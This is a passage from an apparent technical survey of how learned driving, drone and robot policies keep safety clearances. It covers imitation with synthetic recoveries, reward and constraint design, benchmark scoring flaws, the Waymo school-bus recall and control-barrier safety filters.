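The guarantee also improves. If ε now measures mistakes in the situations the policy itself gets into, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. In the 80-second drive above, a u of 5 would limit the extra cost to 0.2. But u is small only where the expert can recover quickly. Even a good driver may be unable to undo a wrong turn of the wheel five centimetres from a van, so corrections are most useful when they begin further away.

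Collecting the expert's corrections requires letting a flawed policy drive. A kart that falls off a virtual track is put back in the middle of it, but a real car might hit someone before the expert can supply the correct action.

### ChauffeurNet

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) looked for a way to get similar examples without letting an unfinished policy drive a real car. They worked at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, and had about 60 days of continuous human driving, or roughly 30 million examples. Their policy receives a top-down drawing of the road, the route, the traffic lights and other road users, and predicts where the car should be over the next two seconds.

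On a narrow street with a parked vehicle, the policy trained only to copy human drivers would get stuck behind the vehicle or drive into it, even when there was room to pass.

The researchers therefore added made-up driving mistakes to the training data. They took recorded paths, shifted the midpoint by up to 50 cm along and across the road, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. The policy learns from these examples how to return after drifting. Each one had a tenth of the weight of a real example in training, so that the policy would not learn to swerve.

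One new loss penalizes overlap between the car's predicted outline and other road users, and another penalizes overlap between that outline and anything that is not road. Both penalize only contact and don't set a distance to keep. Bansal and colleagues added them because the recordings contain no collisions, so the policy would otherwise learn to avoid collisions only implicitly, which they say "will not generalize well". With recorded paths alone, the collision loss would stop having an effect once the policy copied them closely, but it stays active because some of the invented paths do collide.

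There may still be a small incentive to leave room. The predicted outline is a map of probabilities, so when the car is beside a van, an uncertain prediction can slightly overlap the van even if the car's most likely position is clear of it. Bansal and colleagues counted collisions instead of measuring clearances, so the size of any effect is unknown.

They compared five versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation.

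| Version | Passing a parked car | Recovering from a bad position before a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | Hits it about half the time, sometimes gets stuck | Never |
| With invented mistakes | Hits it about half the time | At lower speeds |
| With the new losses as well | Hits it about half the time | At lower speeds |
| The same, with copying weighted half as much | Hits it about half the time | Always |
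| The same, with copying switched off for a random half of examples | Hits it 10% of the time | Always |

The third row is surprising because explicit losses for collisions and leaving the road made little difference beside the parked car while the policy also had to copy the driver in every example. The policy improved only when it was trained on some examples with the new losses alone. That version still grazed the edge of the road twice when it tried to go round a slow car it had approached much too fast. The version with half-weight copying did better there. Some of the starting speeds may have been too high for any driver to avoid contact.

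On 10,000 recorded examples, the version trained only to copy predicted the human's path more accurately than the final version. This test was open-loop, meaning that the policy's output never moved the car. The final version did far better in a closed-loop test, where the policy drives and has to deal with the results. It also drove a real car through turns and stop signs, although the researchers judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

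### A reward that starts at one metre

Four years later, Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo, Google and Berkeley added reinforcement learning in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). They trained a policy to increase both its expected reward and the probability it assigns to the human driver's actions. Both goals guide the policy where recordings are plentiful, but the reward has more influence in rare situations.

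They describe the reward as simple, and it is an explicit clearance criterion. With d as the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle's outline, the collision part is

R = min(d − 1, 0).

The car loses no points when it is at least 1 m from an obstacle, 0.6 points per step at 40 cm, and 1 point per step at contact. A second penalty works the same way for the edge of the road, also starting at 1 m, with a maximum of 2 points. The researchers compared these graded penalties with a reward of −1 for a collision or leaving the road and 0 otherwise. The graded version led to fewer failures, and small distance allowances worked better than none. The test is similar to Hao's comparison for the robot arm, but with human driving in the training data.

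The recordings came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. To pick out the hardest segments, the researchers used a separate classifier that estimated how likely an automated planner was to have a collision or near miss in each one. The table covers policies trained on the hardest 10%, the training data with which every method did best overall. A failure is any collision or departure from the road, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

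| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

Closed-loop imitation also copies human drivers, but it trains in a simulator, where its errors affect what happens next. In the hardest segments, it failed about a quarter less often than behaviour cloning, and the combined method failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation. The first difference suggests how much it helps to train on the results of one's own mistakes, and the second suggests how much a stated distance adds, although the algorithms differ in other ways.

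The combined method loses its advantage on ordinary driving. Over all segments, it failed slightly more often than closed-loop imitation, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. It also covered 88% of the human's distance, against 98% for behaviour cloning. Lu and colleagues recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety by adding a small reward for progress, so the shortfall came partly from a reward that ignored progress.

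Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures from each of the two better methods by type. Closed-loop imitation clipped the side of an object in 16 of its failures and left the road in eight. The combined method clipped an object in eight and left the road in two. They suggest that a policy without a collision penalty is insensitive to small contacts during otherwise realistic driving, as in the narrow-street example.

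But the combined method caused seven collisions by moving into the wrong lane, while closed-loop imitation caused none. Other vehicles also hit the combined method's car 15 times, compared with six times for closed-loop imitation. In the simulator, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and cannot brake in response, so a car that slows more than the human did can be hit from behind. Some of those collisions would probably not happen on a real road.

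### Scoring a path by rules

Recent driving models often learn from a score that rewards safe paths as well as from human recordings. Much of this work uses NAVSIM, a benchmark built from about 120 hours of real driving. The planner proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a simulator checks it against the recorded traffic. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the first version's formula as

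score = NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12.

NC scores a path for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, EP for progress and C for comfort, each from 0 to 1. A path that causes a collision gets a total of 0 regardless of its other scores. A path on which the car waits behind a van and makes half the possible progress can total 0.79, while one that makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision check totals at most 0.58.

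This score penalizes some near misses but does not require a specific clearance. A car driving parallel to a parked van is not on course to hit it, so the car can pass 10 cm away without a penalty.

The second version adds factors for wrong-way driving and red lights, and terms for lane keeping and smoothness. According to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), this version also waives a penalty when the human driver broke the same rule in that scene. This prevents unfair penalties, such as for having to cross a line to get round an obstruction, but it also lets human behaviour override the stated rule.

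Designers use these scores in training as well as testing. According to *LaWanle* (2026), some planners learn to predict the rule-based score of each candidate path, while others use the score as a reward for reinforcement learning. *Driving on Registers* (2026) trains a planner called DrivoR to predict the scores and finds that it beats a version that differs only in how it scores paths. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) runs imitation and reinforcement learning in parallel and tests whether the resulting planner can do better than the human driver in scenes where the human drove poorly.

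A high NAVSIM score is weaker evidence of safe driving if the planner trained on the same score. DrivoR, for example, trains with the benchmark's default weights. Good results then show that the planner learned what the scoring formula covers, but they are little evidence about distances the formula ignores.

### Unfamiliar scenes

*Mimir* (2025) notes that scenes in the standard NAVSIM test resemble the training data and that surrounding traffic does not react. A harder set, navhard, adds 5,462 artificial scenes to 450 real ones. These artificial scenes begin from altered positions, as if the car had strayed from its course. *SV-WAM* (2026) reports much lower scores on navhard for every method it compares.

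*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the harder test, gives the leaderboard as of March 2026. PDM-Closed, a planner based on written rules, had the highest score, 56.6 out of 100, with DrivoR close behind. PDM-Closed had scored 89.1 on the original test, but harder scenes account for only part of the drop because the newer formula is also stricter. The comparison with DrivoR favours PDM-Closed, which receives the true positions of other road users, while DrivoR works from camera images.

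Training on dangerous scenes can help a planner in places it has not seen. *CriticalScenes* (2026) generated realistic images of critical situations, trained planners on them and tested them in a different simulator, over 2,000 runs. SparseDrive, a planner that chooses from a fixed set of path shapes, collided in 52.7% of runs before this training and 28.2% after it. Its set of path shapes also grew from 18 to 27, but without the new training, the larger set raised collisions to 57.0%. As with ChauffeurNet, the safer planner was further from the human's path in the open-loop test.

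The same scenes barely helped another planner, UniAD. Its collision rate fell from 66.7% to 65.2%, and frontal and side collisions became slightly more common, even though its open-loop scores improved a lot. Dangerous examples therefore don't guarantee that a planner will get much better at avoiding collisions, even when it gets better at predicting the recorded path.

More copying can even make driving worse. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to drive through scenes reconstructed from recordings. Training it longer on recorded driving gave the smallest open-loop error in its group, but also added the most runs that scored zero through the policy's own fault. According to the paper, once the policy reaches a position the human never occupied, the recording describes a different place and moment in the traffic. In such positions, the final method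 therefore takes only the car's sideways placement in the lane from the recording.

Compared with training on recordings alone, that method reduced the number of turn scenes in which the car left its route from 21 to three, and the number in which it left the road from 14 to six. Learning to return to the lane left the distance to other vehicles largely unchanged, and the number of scenes in which the policy was at fault for hitting a vehicle ahead stayed at 15 per training run.

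Researchers have also returned to collecting corrections, although LaWanle observes that most additional training still uses situations from recordings. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) collected about 51,000 new examples guided by the policy's own driving and mixed them with the original training data so that the policy would not forget what it had learned. In one test scene, the retrained policy slows and moves left in time to avoid a collision.

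*Improving While Deployed* (2026) further trains a driving policy on moments when a person took over. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the original policy braked at only about 2.5 m/s² and hit them in simulation. After the further training, it braked earlier, reached about 3.8 m/s² and almost stopped. A method with predefined collision-avoidance goals did slightly better at meeting oncoming vehicles, whose movements are fairly predictable, but the policy trained on takeovers did best at passing obstacles while traffic came the other way.

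### What caution costs

*WorkIng* (2026), a study of highway roadworks, points out that open-loop tests cannot show how much progress a planner gives up for safety, because the recording fixes how far the car travels. Closed-loop tests can measure this loss. The clearest measurement is Lu and colleagues' 10-point drop in progress, which later groups have tried to reduce.

*RAD-2* (2026) trains one network to propose paths and another to judge them. It reports that, after imitation learning, improving both networks with reinforcement learning was critical to balancing safety and efficiency. The carmaker Xiaomi makes a similar claim in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026). After reinforcement learning in a simulator, its policy had fewer collisions and more time to react in 1,000 test scenes, and the company says it stayed competitive on efficiency. Both results come from the developers' own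 tests, and neither establishes that a policy can become more cautious without losing efficiency.

Comfort is harder to judge. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained only on rewards swerved and accelerated abruptly, and adding imitation brought its steering and braking close to the human pattern. Later benchmarks score comfort by applying thresholds to measures of the car's motion. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) lists the six used in a common version, which cover acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A stationary car has a value of zero for all six, so a policy could score well for comfort by stopping permanently, and the score means little without a measure of progress.

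### The Waymo school-bus recall

In 2025, news outlets widely reported that Waymo's driverless taxis had failed to keep a distance required by law. Every US state requires vehicles to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, one of them while a student was still in the road. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six more in Atlanta between May and 11 November. Neither city reported injuries, so all 25 would have counted as safe in a test based only on collisions.

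The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025. According to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026), Waymo finished updating 2,895 vehicles on 17 November and filed the recall, number 25E084, on 10 December. Austin's school district told CBS News, in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), that Waymo had refused its request to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and had received its 20th citation by 1 December, after the announced fix.

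In its recall report, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo attributes the fault to a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A car could stop for a bus, classify itself as in the way, and drive on to clear the road. Waymo says the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding people kept working throughout.

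Waymo attributes the fault to a designed feature that conflicted with the duty to stop, rather than to a distance copied from human drivers, so this is not clear evidence about learned margins. Waymo's explanation may be incomplete, because the recall covers software released from 20 August 2025 onwards, while Atlanta's count starts in May.

The case does show that adding a rule to a complex driving system does not always determine how it behaves. A rule about giving way to buses interfered with a rule about stopping for them, and the correction may have missed some cases. On 9 November 2026, Reuters reported that NHTSA was examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

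That count shows that the fix was incomplete, since a complete fix would have left no incidents after the update, but it does not show that the fix made things worse. Nearly a year passed between the update and the new investigation, about twice as long as between Atlanta's first cases and the update, so most incidents could fall after the update even if they became less frequent. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The absence of citations is encouraging but does not prove that every car now stops, because a citation requires someone to record and report the violation.

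### Tesla's camera-based system

NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Tesla describes the system as end-to-end, with neural networks going from camera images to driving commands. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that NHTSA has raised the investigation from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a step that indicates a problem may exist. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, it covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents, including the death of a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognize that its cameras' view was impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla has since updated how the system detects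 poor visibility, but the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents. The findings suggest a problem with perception more than with distance-keeping, since a policy cannot keep a margin from a vehicle it has not detected. NHTSA (2026) has also opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. The petition cites three videos and no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant it.

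## A quadrotor trained under a clearance constraint

A distance term in a reward needs a weight, and the right weight is hard to guess, as Hao found with the robot arm. In constrained training, the designer instead sets a limit on safety cost, and the algorithm adjusts the weight during training until the policy keeps to the limit. Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues used this method in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) to train a quadrotor to fly between pillars. Their safety cost depends on distance, so the limit is an explicit clearance criterion.

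### A weight that adjusts itself

Let J(θ) be the task cost of a policy with parameters θ, C(θ) its safety cost and α the limit. Training should make J as small as possible while keeping C at or below α. The Lagrangian combines the two:

L(θ, λ) = J(θ) + λ(C(θ) − α).

The multiplier λ is the weight on safety. Training alternates between two updates,

θ ← θ − η₁ ∇L(θ, λ)

λ ← max(0, λ + η₂(C(θ) − α)),

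where ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to θ, and η₁ and η₂ are step sizes. The first update lowers the combined cost. The second raises the multiplier while the policy breaks the limit and lowers it, never below zero, while the policy is within it.

Suppose the only parameter is the clearance d, in metres, at which a drone passes a pillar. The detour penalty is d², the safety cost is 1 − d, and the limit on the safety cost is 0.5, so the drone has to stay at least 0.5 m away. The gradient with respect to d is 2d − λ. If d and λ both start at zero, with step sizes of 0.25 for d and 1 for λ, training proceeds as follows.

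| Round | Clearance d | Safety cost | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.125 m | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.281 m | 0.719 | 1.094 |
| 4 | 0.414 m | 0.586 | 1.180 |
| 5 | 0.502 m | 0.498 | 1.178 |
| 6 | 0.545 m | 0.455 | 1.132 |

In round 2, the gradient is 0 − 0.5, so d rises by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 m. The safety cost is then 0.375 over the limit, and λ rises by that amount. The clearance overshoots slightly before settling at 0.5 m, with λ at 1. A designer using a fixed weight would have to know in advance that 1 was the right value, because a weight of 0.5 gives a clearance of only 0.25 m. Tan and colleagues point out that with a fixed weight, a limit only adds a constant to the objective, so stating one would not change the policy.

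The overshoot is a known weakness of the method, and with larger step sizes the multiplier can keep oscillating. Even so, *Physical AI* reports that in Safety Gym, a set of simulated safety tasks, Lagrangian methods stayed within the safety limits more consistently than constrained policy optimization, which restricts each policy update directly. In the same tasks, policies trained without a constraint earned high rewards but broke the limits.

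An early test produced a modest gain in clearance. Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Safety Constraints in Autonomous Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to drive among fixed obstacles. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without a Lagrangian constraint. The safety cost was the car's speed whenever an obstacle was within 0.5 m, so the car could reduce it by slowing down or keeping away. The average minimum clearance on successful runs rose from 0.61 to 0.67 m. Collisions barely changed, from 3.75% to 3.5%, while success fell from 96.25% to 94.5%. In the remaining 2% of runs, the constrained car neither crashed nor finished, because it sometimes stopped abruptly instead of risking a collision. Angulo and colleagues conclude that the constraint did not sacrifice overall performance,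 and the loss was indeed small.

### How a total can hide a collision

Angulo and colleagues limited the expected total cost of a run, the usual form of constraint. With this limit, a little risk over a long time can add up to the same total as a lot of risk over a short time.

Suppose a flight has 300 steps. Each step adds a penalty of 1 if the drone is inside an obstacle, 0.1 if it is at a comfortable distance from one, and 0 if it is in open space. The limit on the total is 20. A drone that flies alongside a wall at a comfortable distance for the whole flight totals 30 and breaks the limit, while a drone that spends 15 steps inside a pillar and the rest in open space totals 15 and stays within it.

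A limit on the worst single step would separate the two flights correctly, with scores of 0.1 and 1. However, the maximum depends on just one step of each flight, so training would learn nothing from the steps that were nearly as bad. Tan and colleagues use a smooth approximation called log-mean-exp:

C = (1/κ) · ln[(1/T) · Σ exp(κcₜ)],

where cₜ is the cost of step t, T is the number of steps and κ sets how strongly the worst steps dominate. With their setting of κ = 20, the flight along the wall scores 0.10 and the flight through the pillar 0.85. Even a single step inside the pillar would score 0.71. A limit of 0.35 therefore allows the first flight and rules out the others.

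The researchers measured how well each score separates flights with collisions from flights without, using the chance that a random colliding flight scores higher than a random collision-free one. Guessing would give 0.5. The smooth maximum reached 0.998, the exact maximum 1.000 and the total only 0.697. The total also changes with the length of the flight, so a limit chosen for nine-second flights is not equally strict for 18-second ones.

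*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot arms inside a learned video simulator, uses an intermediate approach. It limits the average predicted chance of contact over the 16 riskiest steps to 0.2. In its main test, it completed 8.25 percentage points more tasks without a collision than the best competing method. When obstacles were in places not used in training, it was only competitive with the best method that did not use a learned simulator.

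The smooth maximum closes the loophole within a flight, but not entirely between flights. Tan and colleagues use the same formula to combine the 256 flights in a training batch, but with κ = 5, which gives the highest scores less weight. If 254 flights score 0.3 and two score 1, the batch scores just under 0.35 and meets the limit.

### Flying between four pillars

The simulated room contains four vertical pillars, each 0.7 m in radius and at least 1.4 m from the next. The quadrotor flies at up to 1 m/s horizontally, and a training flight lasts 300 steps, or nine seconds. The task cost penalizes deviations from the desired velocity, fast rotation and abrupt commands, but has no term for obstacles. The simulator's equations are differentiable, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in any parameter would affect the rest of the flight, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning estimates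 this by trial and error.

Outside a pillar, the safety cost of a step is about exp(−4s), where s is the clearance in metres. The cost is close to 1 at the surface, 0.37 at 25 cm and 0.14 at 50 cm, and the limit of 0.35 corresponds to a clearance of about 26 cm. Inside a pillar the cost keeps rising but never exceeds 2, so the multiplier can rise by at most 0.083 in one round and fall by at most 0.018. When Tan and colleagues tried a cost that grows without bound inside obstacles, violations raised the multiplier a lot, safe flights hardly lowered it, and it grew throughout training.

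They tested each policy in 10,240 scenarios, all with a pillar between the start and the goal. Success means coming within 0.2 m of the goal. The clearance column gives the 5th percentile of minimum clearance, so 5% of flights came closer to an obstacle than the value shown.

| Training method | Success | Collisions | Clearance, 5th percentile | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth maximum, limit 0.35 | 100% | 0.44% | 0.018 m | 1.17 |
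| Fixed distance penalty | 100% | 0% | 0.665 m | 1.70 |
| Total cost, limit 5 | 10.3% | 4.12% | 0.042 m | 6.40 |
| Total cost, limit 40 | 97.7% | 92.75% | −0.664 m | 0.52 |
| Smooth maximum, λ fixed at 4 | 100% | 99.23% | −0.662 m | 0.34 |
| Smooth maximum, λ fixed at 16 | 67.9% | 8.66% | −0.044 m | 6.76 |
| Smooth maximum, λ fixed at 32 | 19.4% | 0.29% | 0.081 m | 12.05 |

The cost formula helps explain why neither limit on the total worked. Hovering 1 m from a pillar for a whole training flight adds up to 5.5, so the strict limit could discourage the drone from waiting at a safe goal. Flying through the middle of a pillar at full speed adds up to a little under 80, so a policy could do that on half of its training flights and still average 40. A limit between the two might have worked better. These policies also used a different training algorithm, so the type of limit may not account for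 the whole difference.

The multiplier in Tan and colleagues' method settled at 2.29. This is surprising because a policy trained with the multiplier fixed at 4, which puts more weight on safety, flew through pillars almost every time. The adaptive multiplier started at 8, which may have pushed the policy to fly around the pillars early on, so that a smaller weight was then enough to keep it doing so. A run with the multiplier fixed at 8 or 2.29 could test this, but Tan and colleagues do not report one.

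The fixed distance penalty, which comes from an earlier drone project, gave the safest policy in the table. The constrained policy had a 31% lower task cost, but its clearance was 1.8 cm, compared with 66.5 cm under the fixed penalty. Tan and colleagues measure clearance from the drone's centre of mass, so a drone 19 cm across, like those in the four-drone races, would have touched a pillar in at least 5% of flights. The constrained policy also averaged 0.571 on the smooth maximum in these tests, above the limit of 0.35, probably because every test flight had a pillar in the way, while training used random starts and goals.

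### Reaching the goal through an obstacle

In a harder test, the researchers doubled the number of pillars to eight and reduced the smallest gap from 1.4 to 0.5 m. Over 2,112 flights, the constrained policy still reached the goal 99.0% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the policy with the fixed penalty. But the constrained policy's 5th-percentile clearance was −0.192 m.

Tan and colleagues give no collision rate for this test, but the percentile implies that at least 5% of flights went 19 cm or more into a pillar. Collision-free success with eight pillars was therefore at most 95%, and it may have been much lower. Since only 1% of flights failed to reach the goal, at least 4% must have flown through a pillar and still counted as successes. This is possible because a simulated pillar does not stop the drone and contact does not count as failure. The policy with the multiplier fixed at 4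 is the extreme case, with 100% success and 99.23% collisions.

The fixed-penalty policy did worse on both measures, with a 5th-percentile clearance of −0.383 m. It had learned to stay at least about 66 cm from pillars, but a drone in the middle of a 50 cm gap is only 25 cm from each side. In the examples the researchers show, it fails in a narrow passage and at goals close to a pillar. The constrained policy kept a smaller margin, although even its 26 cm limit is slightly too large for the narrowest gaps.

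### Known pillars and stand-in obstacles

All these policies receive the drone's state and the exact position and radius of every pillar. Tan and colleagues assume this information to study the constraint separately from perception, and leave camera-based flight to future work. The results therefore don't show how a policy would perform if an obstacle's position or size were estimated wrongly, or if the obstacle weren't detected.

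Moving to another simulator reduced the clearance. In Gazebo, which models the flight controller and the drone's motion in more detail, the deepest overlap in each flight averaged 19 mm over 100 flights, up from 0.1 mm, and the worst was 97 mm. The researchers then flew a real quadrotor, tracking its position with a motion-capture system and onboard motion sensors. They could not reproduce the pillars exactly, so they used other objects as stand-ins while the policy flew around virtual cylinders. They repeated ten of the 100 Gazebo cases this way, with no overlaps. On a separate 12-leg course through a cluttered centre, the drone stayed clear on 11 legs and went up to 8 cm into a virtual pillar on the other.

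Tan and colleagues suggest representing the obstacles as larger than they are. This needs no retraining if the designer changes only the sizes given to the policy. They also prove that, under certain conditions, training keeps returning to policies that meet the limit to within any chosen tolerance. The proof does not show that the final policy will be one of these or that every flight will be safe. The step sizes used in practice also differ from those assumed in the proof.

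### Humanoids and other legged robots

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, enforce a training constraint without a multiplier. In each round, the algorithm computes the PPO parameter change and applies it if it is acceptable based on an estimate of the safety cost. Otherwise, the algorithm applies the closest change that satisfies the safety condition.

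The Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, learned to walk, squat and crawl within limits on posture, such as keeping its base at least 40 cm above the ground while squatting. The walking policy broke its limits much less often than one trained with plain PPO, and eventually reached comparable reward. For squatting, the method was safer than a Lagrangian version of PPO and performed about as well. PPO with a well-chosen safety penalty did equally well, so the method's advantage there was mainly that it avoided the search for the right penalty.

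In the same study, Mestres and colleagues trained a small Crazyflie drone to stay at least 10 cm from obstacles, some of which flew towards it. They describe its task reward as comparable to that of PPO with fixed safety penalties, but also say that PPO was less safe and earned a higher reward, so the constraint appears to have reduced the reward somewhat. Increasing the penalties made PPO unstable. On the real drone, the constrained policy avoided the obstacles, but the researchers do not report the number of trials or the clearances.

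Their mathematics also shows that a limit on the expected total cost of a flight keeps flights with violations rare if the limit is well below the cost of a single violation. Suppose each step inside the 10 cm margin costs 1 and the expected total is at most 0.05. Every flight with a violation adds at least 1, so no more than 5% of flights can have one. But Mestres and colleagues discount later costs by 1% per step, so a violation near the end of a 1,000-step flight adds almost nothing to the total. With that discount, their formula gives a bound of more than 100% for both robots, which guarantees nothing. They acknowledge that the experiments do not meet all the assumptions of their theory.

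Legged robots often have many limits at once, on joints, forces and posture. According to *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), engineers find limits in physical units easier to tune than weights, but Lagrangian methods need an extra value estimate for each limit and become less stable as limits are added. An alternative, Constraints as Terminations, gives each violation a chance of ending the training episode. If the episode ends, the robot loses its future reward. This method works with ordinary PPO. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) notes that constraints also reduce the work of designing rewards.

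Ending an episode after a violation gives the controller no earlier signal that it is nearing the limit. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) therefore uses a penalty that begins shortly before the limit and stays bounded as the robot reaches it. Tan and colleagues' safety cost has the same two properties.

### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model for a simulated household robot, with a Lagrangian constraint on unsafe events such as getting stuck in corners, knocking over fragile objects and touching dangerous equipment. Over three kinds of task, the model averaged 3.4 unsafe events per run, compared with 20.9 for FLaRe, a leading method without the constraint. Its average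 success rate was slightly higher, at 81% compared with 78%.

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) retested the method as a baseline for their own, counting a run as successful only if the robot reached its goal without a violation. The constraint raised this rate from 45% to 59% for navigation and from 15% to 34% for fetching objects. When they changed the colours in the scenes, these rates fell by only three to five points, but average safety cost rose from 1.8 to 3.4 for navigation and from 9.0 to 15.1 for fetching. Most of the extra violations must therefore have happened in runs that were already unsafe or unsuccessful. Tayal and Nambi attribute the increase to a multiplier that fits the costs seen in training and cannot adjust later.

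Tayal and Nambi's own method drops the trade-off between reward and safety in most situations. A second network estimates the worst safety margin the robot will have from its current state onward. Where the estimate is comfortably positive, training optimizes only for the task, and elsewhere it optimizes only for safety. This raised safe success to 68% for navigation and 49% for fetching. In a separate test with a small wheeled robot, they used the estimate as a Lagrangian penalty instead, and safe success fell from 54% to 33%. Nobody has yet independently repeated their comparison of this method with others.

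### When a constraint costs performance

If training has found the best policy, the final multiplier λ is the rate at which the task cost would fall if the designer loosened the limit slightly. In the one-parameter example, λ is 1, and raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the task cost from 0.25 to 0.16. If the best policy without the constraint would already meet the limit, λ falls to zero and the constraint doesn't raise the task cost.

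The household robot comes closest to that case. Bumping into furniture and knocking things over did not help it fetch anything, so it could stop without succeeding less often. The walking humanoid seems similar. Training without a constraint had left both robots with unsafe habits that contributed little to the task.

A constraint raises the task cost when the hazard is on the shortest route. Tan and colleagues' drone had a task cost of 0.34 when it flew through the pillars and 1.17 when it went round them. It still reached every goal because it had enough space and time for the detour. Success falls when the limit leaves too little room for the task, as the strict limit on total cost did. A designer can check for this before training by comparing the required clearance with half the width of the narrowest gap the drone must pass through.

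## Filters that correct a learned policy while it runs

A safety filter tests each action a learned policy proposes against a rule and replaces any action that fails. A constraint applied only in training does not give the finished controller such a check on its distance to a hazard. The designer writes the filter's rule, so the margin it enforces is explicit. But if the filter also runs during training, it changes what the policy learns, and the policy may not learn to keep a margin without it.

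### A speed limit that falls near the wall

Suppose a robot is 1 m from a wall and must stay at least 0.3 m away. It has 0.7 m to spare. If h is the spare distance and ḣ its rate of change, a barrier condition limits how fast h may shrink:

ḣ ≥ −αh.

Here α is a constant that the designer chooses, say 1 per second. A robot driving straight at the wall at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh, which limits v to 0.7 m/s here. If the policy outputs 2 m/s, the filter sends 0.7 m/s to the wheels, but it passes an output of 0.5 m/s through unchanged. The limit falls as the robot gets closer, reaching 0.2 m/s at half a metre from the wall. A robot that always drives at the limit is 3.5 cm from the 0.3 m line after three seconds and never crosses it. Engineers call h a control barrier function if the robot always has some action that satisfies the condition.

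Most robots can move in more than one direction, so the filter has to choose among many safe actions. Action projection picks the one closest to the policy's output. If the policy outputs 2 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.7 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. If it can slow by at most 1 m/s every second, it needs v²/2 metres to stop, which is 2 m at a speed of 2 m/s. With α set to 5 per second, the filter would allow 2 m/s until the robot was 0.7 m from the wall, and it would crash. With α set to 1 per second, the filter is stricter than necessary. A robot with 0.7 m to spare can safely drive at up to √(2 × 0.7), or 1.18 m/s, but the filter holds it to 0.7 m/s.

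### Backup policies

A backup filter finds the stopping distance by simulating the proposed action for one step, followed by a simple backup policy such as full braking. If the simulated robot stays safe until it stops, the filter passes the proposed action. Otherwise it applies the backup action. Suppose the same robot acts every 0.1 seconds. At 1 m/s, it would cover 0.1 m in the next step and another 0.5 m while braking, which fits within the 0.7 m. At 1.2 m/s, it would need 0.84 m, so the filter brakes.

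A filter with a fixed backup policy needs no formula for the set of safe states, but it takes more computation, and a weak backup makes it cautious. If the backup brakes only half as hard as the brakes allow, the filter has to step in at a lower speed than necessary. A model predictive safety filter avoids the fixed backup by searching at every step for a sequence of actions that ends in a state known to be safe, but the search has to finish before the next action is due.

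### Why a perfect filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not lower performance compared with the best policy that never fails, even though the filter removes some of the learned policy's options.

The proof uses the largest set of states from which the robot can avoid failure forever, whatever disturbances occur. For the braking robot, this safe set contains every combination of spare distance h and speed v with v ≤ √(2h). An action is safe if every state it could lead to is also in the set. A perfect filter always returns a safe action and never changes an action that was already safe.

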